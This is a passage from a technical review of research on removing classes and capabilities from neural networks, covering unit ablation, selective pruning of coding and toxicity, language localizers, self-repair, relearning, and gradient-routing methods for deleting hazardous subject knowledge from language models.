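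It is also unclear what score a language model should get once a capability is gone. A classifier that can no longer recognize trucks should never answer "truck", but a language model trained on text without code would still correctly predict some of the tokens in a program, especially in the comments. Finding out how many would require training a large model of this kind from scratch, and none of the capability experiments below includes one for comparison.

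### Conflicting results from 2019

The first ablations of selective units in language models used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to rank the units in translation and text-prediction networks by how much information they carried about linguistic features, such as parts of speech. Removing the highest-ranked units did more damage than removing the lowest-ranked ones. That year, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron, the unit that tracks whether a review is favourable. Hayne and colleagues describe the loss of performance as negligible.

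These results are compatible because Dalvi and colleagues removed many units, while Donnelly and Roegiest removed one. The sentiment neuron had seemed special because it classified film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units together. That comparison shows the other units add little to the neuron, but it doesn't show how well they would classify reviews without it. If they carry much the same information, the network can lose its most selective unit and still perform almost as well, as image classifiers often can.

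Newer work on transformers also finds that groups of units selective for grammar matter. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compared ablating the key neurons for a part of speech with ablating random neurons in Llama-3, an open model from Meta.

Ablating the key neurons changed 59.2% of the tags for adjectives, 46.3% for verbs, 37% for adverbs and 22.3% for nouns. Ablating random neurons changed less than 5% for every part of speech.

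The key neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but the comparison doesn't show whether the verb neurons matter only for verbs. They may well matter for related parts of grammar too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that a language model uses the same units for several kinds of agreement, including matching a verb to its subject. Removing units to eliminate one kind would therefore probably damage the others.

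### Pruning the ability to write code

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove a whole capability. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill with good datasets and little risk in a research setting. Their method, selective pruning, needs a forget dataset, which exemplifies the capability, and a retain dataset, which exemplifies everything else. They ran a model on both and calculated for each unit:

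importance for a dataset = average of the activation's absolute value over the dataset

score = importance for the forget dataset ÷ (importance for the retain dataset + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A unit whose activation averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3, and the method prunes the highest-scoring units first.

The selective pruning score also measures selectivity. For a rectified unit, whose activations are never negative, the class selectivity index compares the same two averages. With code as the preferred class, a unit that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text has an index of (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. If r is the score and ε is negligible, the index equals (r − 1) ÷ (r + 1), which rises with r, so both measures rank units in the same order. Both also ignore how active a unit is overall. A unit that averages 0.006 on code and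 0.001 on other text scores about 6, so selective pruning removes it before the first unit, even though it is almost inactive and removing it may change nothing.

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried three other measures of a unit's importance: how often it is active, and the root mean square and standard deviation of its activation. The average absolute value was the most reliable. When they reversed the task, keeping code and forgetting general text, the ranking of the measures changed, and some ways of pruning attention units did worse than random pruning.

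They tested four families of language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. Three of them (OPT, Galactica and Pythia) predict the next token, while RoBERTa fills in masked tokens. The retain dataset was the Pile, a large general text collection, without the portion labelled as coming from the code-sharing site GitHub. In each of 50 steps, they removed 2% of the feed-forward units (over 10,000 in the largest OPT model) and recalculated the scores. Accuracy was the share of 100,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly.

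When accuracy on general text in this OPT model had fallen by 5% of its starting value, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%. The other performance measure was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. By the time perplexity had doubled on general text, it had risen 64-fold on code. Because 64 is 2⁶, the loss had risen six times as much on code as on general text.

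Removing the units clearly damaged coding more than general text, but the model still lost a fifth of its accuracy on general text, which is a severe impairment. Stopping the removal earlier leaves most of the coding ability in place. Python was also harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, just as removing a classifier's ability to recognize trucks can also harm its ability to recognize automobiles.

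The best place to prune depended on the model. For each model, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap across the 50 steps between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text.

| Units pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Removing feed-forward units produced a larger gap between the two abilities than removing attention units in every model except Pythia, where the gaps were almost equal. Removing whole attention heads, which are groups of attention units, produced gaps of only 15 to 19 points on a related measure. The largest gap shows how far performance on the two abilities can diverge, but it may occur at a step where the model is already poor at both.

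Pythia is also the only one of these four families that its developers trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to create redundancy and make capabilities harder to separate, but capabilities separated better in the three families trained with it. The families differ in training data and design too, so dropout is only one possible explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout in AlexNet made single units in the layer where it was applied matter less to particular classes, so the evidence from vision does not settle whether dropout should make capabilities easier or harder to separate.

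Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning that lowers a model's accuracy on code removes its knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text in the format of a program. Accuracy on code isn't enough to tell, because a model that can no longer place brackets and indentation would predict code badly even if it could still explain in plain English how a sorting algorithm works. Distinguishing the two would require testing the knowledge in several formats.

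### A low score from a broken model

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned models to stop them from producing toxic comments, which seemed to harm the models' other abilities much less. They generated 1,000 comments from each model. In GPT-2 Large, removing 6.5% of the attention units reduced the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, removing 0.5% of the feed-forward units and 0.5% of the attention units reduced the share from 1.5% to zero.

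The Llama 2 result is based on about 15 toxic comments out of 1,000, all generated from the same opening words. The evidence that nothing else suffered is also weak. Pochinkov and Schoots used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the score fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the original model's score had little room to fall even if the model had been harmed.

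After a second pruning step of the same size, the model's MMLU score fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. The share of comments over the toxicity threshold stayed at zero because the model's output was garbled. The same problem arose when Wang and colleagues' pruned image classifiers scored 0% on the forget class because they had stopped classifying altogether.

Pochinkov and Schoots attribute the collapse to a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers, because pruning only attention units did not cause it. They suspect that these neurons have very large activations and interact with layer normalization, which rescales each token's list of numbers before a layer uses it. If so, a few units can be indispensable to everything the model does, and a method that ranks units by selectivity could remove them.

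### Later pruning methods

LLM-Eraser, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also chooses which of a language model's weights to prune based on the data to be forgotten. According to Tai and colleagues, it pushes the model's predictions on that data towards a uniform distribution, in which every answer is equally likely. They also list it among the pruning methods that have used gradients successfully to measure importance. A gradient reflects how a weight affects the output, which activations alone cannot show. However, LLM-Eraser did poorly when Tai and colleagues applied it to an image classifier, so a method that works in one kind of network may not work in the other.

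Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that existing methods for making language models forget something work substantially less well on pruned models, in which many weights have been set to zero. They attribute this to the methods' need to update all the weights, which conflicts with keeping the pruned ones at zero. They studied models pruned for efficiency, so their result doesn't measure how well pruning itself removes a capability.

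### Units selective for language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, chose units with a localizer, a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of invented words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 invented words. They then ranked units by a t-value, which measures the difference between a unit's average activations for sentences and for invented words, relative to how much its activation varies.

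Each unit was one entry in the list of numbers that represents a token as it leaves a block. A Llama 3 model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per list has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, and the top 1% is about 1,310. On new material, the selected units responded more to sentences than to arithmetic, C++ code or random characters.

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated language units in ten models and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units, drawn three times from the rest of the model. Given "The quick brown fox", every intact model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top 1% of language units, Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool", and four other models also produced nonsense. With random units removed, most of the five still gave the original ending, and one replaced "dog" with "lamb".

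Ablating as few as 0.125% of the units, or about 160 in the Llama 3 example, noticeably lowered scores on three sets of language tests. The drop was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Scores fell much more for judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a review is positive than for two tasks that involve drawing inferences from a text. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely on other units. Another possibility is that the models were weaker at those tasks from the start and had less accuracy to lose.

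The experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues shows that the selected units are important, but it is weaker evidence that their selectivity makes them important. The selected set might happen to include a few critical units like those Pochinkov and Schoots describe, whose removal would turn any output into nonsense. Comparison with the random sets could not reveal this, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew them only from units outside the selected set. A stricter control would compare the selected units with others of similar activation size.

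Pochinkov and Schoots avoided ablating single entries of the token's list because they considered them the wrong level of detail for most tasks, since a task may not correspond to any one entry. Setting an entry to zero also erases everything the earlier blocks have added to it, whereas removing a feed-forward unit cancels only that unit's contribution.

One can't remove language from a language model and keep its other capabilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its instructions, so it can't do any task given in words. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a model whose only input is text has no way to receive the problem except through language.

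### Units selective for mathematics and social reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues used two more localizers for narrower abilities. One contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The other contrasts ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph or map is out of date. Understanding the belief stories requires theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone else knows or believes.

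Researchers ablated the top 1% of units in ten models. If the arithmetic localizer had found units for demanding reasoning, removing them should hurt most on the hardest questions of a mathematics test. This happened in three models. In four models, removing the theory-of-mind units had a specific effect on questions about characters' beliefs. Effects in the remaining models were weak or absent, and averaging only over the models that fit the pattern makes the effect look stronger than it is across all ten.

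Several months later, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the same researchers, tested these localizers more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the 1% of units with the highest activations according to each localizer, the 1% with the lowest, and 15 random sets, and evaluated the models on three tests of theory of mind and three of mathematical reasoning.

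Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six tests. With only 11 models, or 5 for the tests with pictures, a modest effect could go undetected, but low statistical power doesn't explain all of the results. On one mathematics test, removing the units with the lowest activations did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than removing those from the theory-of-mind localizer.

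Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the materials were too narrow. The arithmetic problems used only addition and subtraction, and there were only 20 stories. They also suggest looking inside the blocks as well as at their outputs. The damage from removing the lowest-activation units may have a simpler cause. A block's output, unlike a rectifier's, can be negative. If "lowest" meant the most negative entries and not those closest to zero, setting them to zero would have changed the output substantially.

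Scoring may also explain part of the difference from the earlier study. AlKhamissi and colleagues took whichever answer the model assigned the higher probability, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer. Written answers are more sensitive to general disruption, because a damaged model can still assign a higher probability to the right option when it can no longer write a usable reply.

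### When other layers compensate

A transformer may still perform well after ablation because of self-repair, in which its remaining parts change their output. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect.

Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the correct token's lead over its closest rival and a later layer adds 1, for a total lead of 4. If nothing else changed, ablating the early layer would reduce the lead to 1. But if the later layer then adds 3 instead of 1, the lead falls only to 3, and this drop of 1 understates the early layer's original contribution of 3. The later layer hides the loss by changing its output, whereas a spare copy in an image classifier can hide a loss without changing its output.

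Normalization alone can cause some compensation when a unit is removed. Suppose a token's vector has two entries, 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Dividing by the length gives 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the first entry to zero reduces the length to 4, so the second entry becomes 1 after the division. Its effect on the next layer grows by a quarter, although no other unit has taken over the removed unit's function.

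Self-repair makes single ablations an unreliable guide to which parts of a model support a capability. It could also undermine pruning, because units that mattered little at first may become important later. Pochinkov and Schoots cite the Hydra effect as a reason to recalculate scores after every step. In one OPT model, recalculating worked slightly better overall than pruning from the original scores. The original scores did slightly better in the early steps, but that lead was close to the range of statistical error. Without recalculation, accuracy on code sometimes rose in the later steps as more units were pruned. This could be a sign of compensation, but Pochinkov and Schoots did not measure what the remaining layers were doing.

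### When further training brings a concept back

Self-repair happens immediately, without any change to the weights, and further training can restore more of what pruning removed. In 2024, Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned the units most strongly associated with a concept and then retrained the models, which quickly recovered their performance. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in units that had already responded to similar concepts.

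This counts against Pochinkov and Schoots's hope that pruning is more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to hide it, because the models could rebuild the concept from the units that remained. But, as in vision, fast relearning alone doesn't show that traces of the original concept survived. Testing for such traces requires a reference model that never learned the concept, which the language experiments lack.

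It is unknown whether a model relearns to code after selective pruning. Pochinkov and Schoots say relearning would be a valuable test, but they did not run it because retraining language models is expensive. Most of that expense comes from training the reference model. Fine-tuning a selectively pruned model on a small set of programs would cost far less. Doing the same with a randomly pruned model that is equally bad at code would show whether selective pruning makes the ability harder to recover.

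### Which parallels with vision have been tested

The most direct comparison comes from Pochinkov and Schoots, who applied selective pruning to both language and vision models. They removed coding ability from language models and single classes from an image classifier for the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

| Class removed | Forget class, before and after | Retained classes, before and after | Membership attack, pruned and retrained |
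|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 93.9% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 89.4% | 3.8%, 3.2% |
| Mushroom | 94.7% → 3.0% | 89.8% → 89.5% | 2.8%, 0.7% |

Removing the rocket class lowered accuracy by less than half a point, whereas removing most of the ability to predict code lowered accuracy on general text by a fifth. The models and measures differ, so these figures don't show how much harder a capability is to remove than a class. But the method was the same, so much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers were trying to remove. A language model can lose code only by getting worse at predicting thousands of tokens that it also needs elsewhere, whereas a classifier loses a class when it stops giving one of its 100 answers.

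The contrast between specific and average damage therefore holds in language models, at least for code. The studies provide much less evidence about which other capabilities suffer, because accuracy on general text is an average, like accuracy over 365 kinds of scene. If mathematics made up 2% of the text, losing half of the accuracy on it would lower the average by only about 1%. The pruned OPT models lost 5% of their accuracy on general text, which could include the loss of several small capabilities. Jamaa and colleagues did test one capability against another, and the damage was not confined to the intended one.

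The parallel with vision networks has been only partly tested when it comes to removing groups of units versus single units. Removing large groups of selective units can affect a transformer's performance, but the best-known removal of a single selective unit, the sentiment neuron, was in a recurrent network. No experiment described here removed the same transformer units both individually and together to test whether the combined loss in performance exceeded the sum of the individual losses. Using redundancy to explain why groups and single units differ is therefore an analogy with vision networks.

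Researchers also haven't tested whether choosing units by selectivity or by measured effect works better for removing a capability from a language model. In image models, units chosen by their contribution to the output were better targets than units chosen by activation. If the same is true of language models, it could explain why the mathematics and theory-of-mind localizers failed, but so could poor test materials. A direct test would select two equally large sets of units in one language model, one by selectivity and one by measured effect, and exclude the critical units from both. It would then remove each set separately and measure the loss on the target capability apart from the loss on a range of other capabilities.

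## Can a network be trained so that a class or capability can be removed cleanly?

Developers can make a class or capability easier to remove by training the network to store the relevant information in a known part, then deleting that part. The best evidence comes from language models with up to 5 billion weights. After the deletion, these models predicted text on the unwanted subject about as badly as models never trained on it, and their predictions on general text were close to those of ordinary models in quality. But the developers had to choose the subject in advance and label at least some of the text about it. Similar training can make an image classifier rely on known filters to recognize a class, though there is less evidence for this.

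### Giving each class its own filters

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, added adjustable gates to the last convolutional layer, one for each pairing of a filter with a class. Each gate is a number from 0 to 1. When the network trains on a picture of a plane, it multiplies each filter's activations by that filter's gate for planes, so a filter with a gate of 0 contributes nothing. Training adjusts the weights and the gates together to minimise

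loss = cross-entropy without gates + λ₁ × cross-entropy with gates + λ₂ × penalty for too many open gates

The penalty leaves only a few gates open for each class, so the network has to learn to recognise a class, such as planes, from a few filters. The pattern of open gates depends on the picture's label and could reveal it, so the network also needs training without the gates. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues used the gates in one epoch out of three and tested the finished network without them.

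A ResNet20 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 91.9% accuracy, against 91.7% with ordinary training, but on ImageNet a ResNet-18 fell from 69.8% to 67.8%. Liang and colleagues say the method does not reduce accuracy, which fits the CIFAR-10 result better than the ImageNet one.

They then removed the filters whose gate for planes was above 0.5, and the CIFAR-10 network stopped recognising planes. An ordinary ResNet20 could still recognise them after losing the 10% of filters most active for planes, about six of 64. This suggests that the gates had left fewer redundant filters for planes, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers chose filters by gate in one network and by activation in the other. A filter that is very active for planes may be just as active for the other classes. The gates also cover only one layer, so earlier layers may still carry enough information to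 relearn the class.

### A switch for every class

Weight filtering takes a trained classifier and learns which filters to switch off to forget each class. In *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering*, Poppi, Sarto and colleagues (2023) froze the original weights and gave every filter a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each class, so a layer with 512 filters in a ten-class network has 5,120 multipliers. To make the network forget trucks, the user scales each filter's weights by its truck multiplier.

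One round of fine-tuning sets all the rows. Half of each batch trains forgetting. For example, a truck picture goes through the network with the truck row selected, and training raises the loss. The other half trains retention, where a truck picture goes through with another class's row selected, such as the frog row, and training lowers the loss. A further penalty keeps most multipliers near 1.

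| Network and dataset | Retained classes, original | Retained, retrained reference | Retained, weight filtering | Forget class, weight filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 80.2% | 18.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 90.5% | 79.7% | 9.3% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.5% | – | 64.4% | 1.5% |

These figures are averages over the classes. (The study's text gives 0% forget-class accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but its results table gives 18.3%.) With weight filtering, the two convolutional networks lost 13 to 14 points of accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes. The loss was far smaller when Poppi and colleagues used random labels to fine-tune a separate ResNet-18 to forget each class, which left accuracy at 90.6% on the retained classes and 0% on the forget class. But weight filtering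 has the advantage that one network can forget any class on request.

In relearning tests on ResNet-18, accuracy on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes did not return to its original level within 100 epochs. But the original weights remain, and anyone who can set the multipliers to 1 can restore the original network immediately. Weight filtering is therefore useful for switching classes off in a network one controls, but it does not erase anything from a copy that includes the multipliers.

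### How gradient routing works

Gradient routing controls where a network stores information while it is first learning it. In ordinary training, a forward pass computes a prediction, and a backward pass computes the gradients that determine how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and changed the backward pass according to the text. To confine virology to a reserved part of a language model, for example, a developer would:

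1. Reserve some units before training.
2. Run each piece of text through the whole model, including the reserved units.
3. For virology text, multiply the gradients outside the reserved part by zero, so that only the reserved part learns from it.
4. For other text, update the weights as usual.
5. After training, delete the reserved units.

To see why this helps, suppose the right prediction is 10 and the model predicts a + b, where a comes from the general part and b from the reserved part. Both start at 0. Ordinary training changes them equally until each is 5, so deleting the reserved part leaves a prediction of 5. If training can change only b, then b rises to 10, and deleting the reserved part leaves a prediction of 0.

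The same example shows how routing can work when some virology text has no label. Suppose labelled text has already raised b to 9, and training on unlabelled text then updates both parts. The remaining error is only 1, so a rises to 0.5 and b to 9.5. Deleting b now leaves 0.5 instead of 5. Once the reserved part can handle a subject, little error is left for the general part to learn from, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

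They found signs of absorption in a model with 303 million weights. They routed a single token, "California", to one entry in the list of numbers the model holds for each token. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed.

### First attempts at removing a subject

Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted it to forget stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They compared their method with data filtering, which is training a new model without the unwanted text. The filtered model serves the same purpose as the retrained reference in vision.

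When every unwanted story was labelled, filtering was the method most robust to retraining on 64 of those stories. When some stories lacked labels, routing removed more than filtering did, because the filtered model had trained on the unlabelled stories in the ordinary way. However, routing raised the loss on other stories, and the loss rose further as more data was routed.

Removal was less clean in a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. They measured the loss on biology texts relevant to bioweapons and on general web text.

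| Text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon-related biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deleting the units at first harmed performance on general text more than on biology. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair this damage, and then for up to 20 steps on two biology texts to see how easily the knowledge returned. Afterwards, perplexity was about 20% above its original level on biology and 3% above on general text, so the remaining damage was selective but modest. It was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, which means the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

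### Routing in every layer

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It applies to every layer and blocks updates to the general weights directly. The earlier method blocked gradients at the units' activations and let some updates through. SGTM also switches off the reserved part when the model trains on text labelled as harmless, so that the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally.

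In the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. They compared the resulting model with two filtered models, one trained without biology articles and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science.

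After deletion, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the less strictly filtered one, probably because articles on these subjects contain some biology. The looser filter let that biology into the model, while the strict one removed the rest of those articles along with it. On general subjects, the SGTM model did slightly worse than an ordinary model, equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less compute (the study gives both figures).

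To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model did.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model altered with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained with the strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
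| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of unwanted text. The SGTM model took seven times as long as the RMU model to relearn biology, about as long as models trained on little or no biology. Part of this resistance may come from its slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that had stopped training early and was equally good on general text. The two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

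They tested tolerance of missing labels by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model, which had 64 million weights and learned from stories in English and Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the general weights in larger models, although even the largest was tiny. Spanish is also easy to remove because it shares few words with English.

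The researchers also found direct evidence of absorption. When they turned masking off and measured the gradients, Spanish text changed the reserved weights proportionally more than the general ones. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked.

### Several removable subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to every feed-forward layer. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the general weights. On general text, the model sometimes runs with a random module switched on, so that it works equally well with or without modules.

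Roland and colleagues measured performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. In a test with children's stories, a GRAM model without the module for stories about deadlines scored 0.61 on those stories, close to the 0.65 of a model that had never trained on them. The score was still far from zero because training on other stories gives a model most of what it needs to predict a story about a deadline.

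They then trained models with 800 million weights on general text and on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the text. Deleting modules removed the subjects about as well as filtering did, and one GRAM model replaced five filtered ones. After fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subjects, GRAM stayed close to the filtered models, but a finished model that had been further trained to give uncertain predictions on those subjects recovered most of what it had lost.

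A simpler method did equally well in this test. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when half the training data had no labels. In the second case, its average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

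Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. At larger sizes, models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject. But the researchers note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, so a growing gap doesn't mean that the remaining ability is harmless. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

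### Moving knowledge after training

All these methods require training a language model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues instead tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already been trained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

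REX finds the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text, copies them, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

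In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model far larger than the others in this section, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on a broad knowledge test by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the hazardous biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

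In the fine-tuning result, REX puts the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. This is useful to a developer who wants to keep training a model before releasing it. The result does not show how quickly someone with only the public version could restore the knowledge.

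### Does reserving a small part avoid the cost of selectivity?

Rewarding class selectivity in all hidden units lowered accuracy in every image classifier that Leavitt and Morcos tested. This is a reason to expect that separating subjects inside a network will also reduce its performance. But gradient routing constrains the network much less. In the Wikipedia model, more than 98% of the feed-forward units were under no pressure to specialise in biology or to avoid sharing features among other subjects.

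| Method | Where the network has to specialise | Reported cost to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Class gates, ImageNet | Every filter in the last convolutional layer | 1.9 points of accuracy |
| SGTM, Wikipedia | 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units per block | 5–6% of training compute |
| GRAM, children's stories | One small added module per subject | Compute ratio of 0.94, against 0.96 for filtering |
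| REX, Qwen3.5 | Added experts | Less than 3 points on a broad knowledge test |

These losses in performance are small but not zero, and the studies measure them differently, so the table can't show which method loses the least. None of the studies compared routing with a reward for selectivity in the same network. The loss also depends on more than the size of the reserved part. In the bilingual model, where Spanish made up about 60% of the text, SGTM's English was only about as good as a filtered model's was 80% of the way through training. That is a much larger loss than for biology, although the reserved part was similarly small. Together with Cloud and colleagues' results from routing children's stories, this suggests that routing reduces performance least when the unwanted subject is a small share of the data.

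Reserving a small part of the network for one subject can't separate it from another subject that depends on the same knowledge. If vaccine design and weapon design need the same virology, deleting that knowledge harms both. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method in such cases.

### Choosing the subject and labelling the data

With gradient routing, the developer has to decide what may need removing before the model learns it. If someone finds an unexpected dangerous capability in a finished model, there is no module trained to hold it that they can delete. REX relaxes this requirement, but it still needs a collection of text on the unwanted subject and further training.

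Starting routing partway through training may be enough. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) trained models with SGTM applied for all of the steps, none of them, or only the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The study used SGTM to make biology less entangled with other subjects, to test how entanglement affects the harm done by unlearning.

Absorption reduces the need for complete labels. But in the tests with artificially missing labels, the labelled examples resembled the unlabelled ones. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of dangerous text, such as laboratory advice in informal language, and the reserved part might then never learn to handle it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment used a real classifier with natural errors, but only for one broad subject.

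Other researchers are trying to avoid hand-chosen categories. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) groups training text by meaning without labels and routes each group to a separate block of weights. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, separate the contributions of individual data sources while letting the model learn from all of them together. Both methods could give a developer more choice later about what to remove, but a dangerous capability may draw on many groups or sources.

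Reserving parts of the network may also prove unnecessary. *DETER* (2026) periodically suppresses a subject throughout the model during training, without setting any weights aside. It also cites work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents tolerates labelling errors if the model has enough training compute. Better token filtering could reduce the main advantage that gradient routing has shown so far.

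Neither filtering nor routing stops a user from putting the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are. The SGTM and GRAM experiments also measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.
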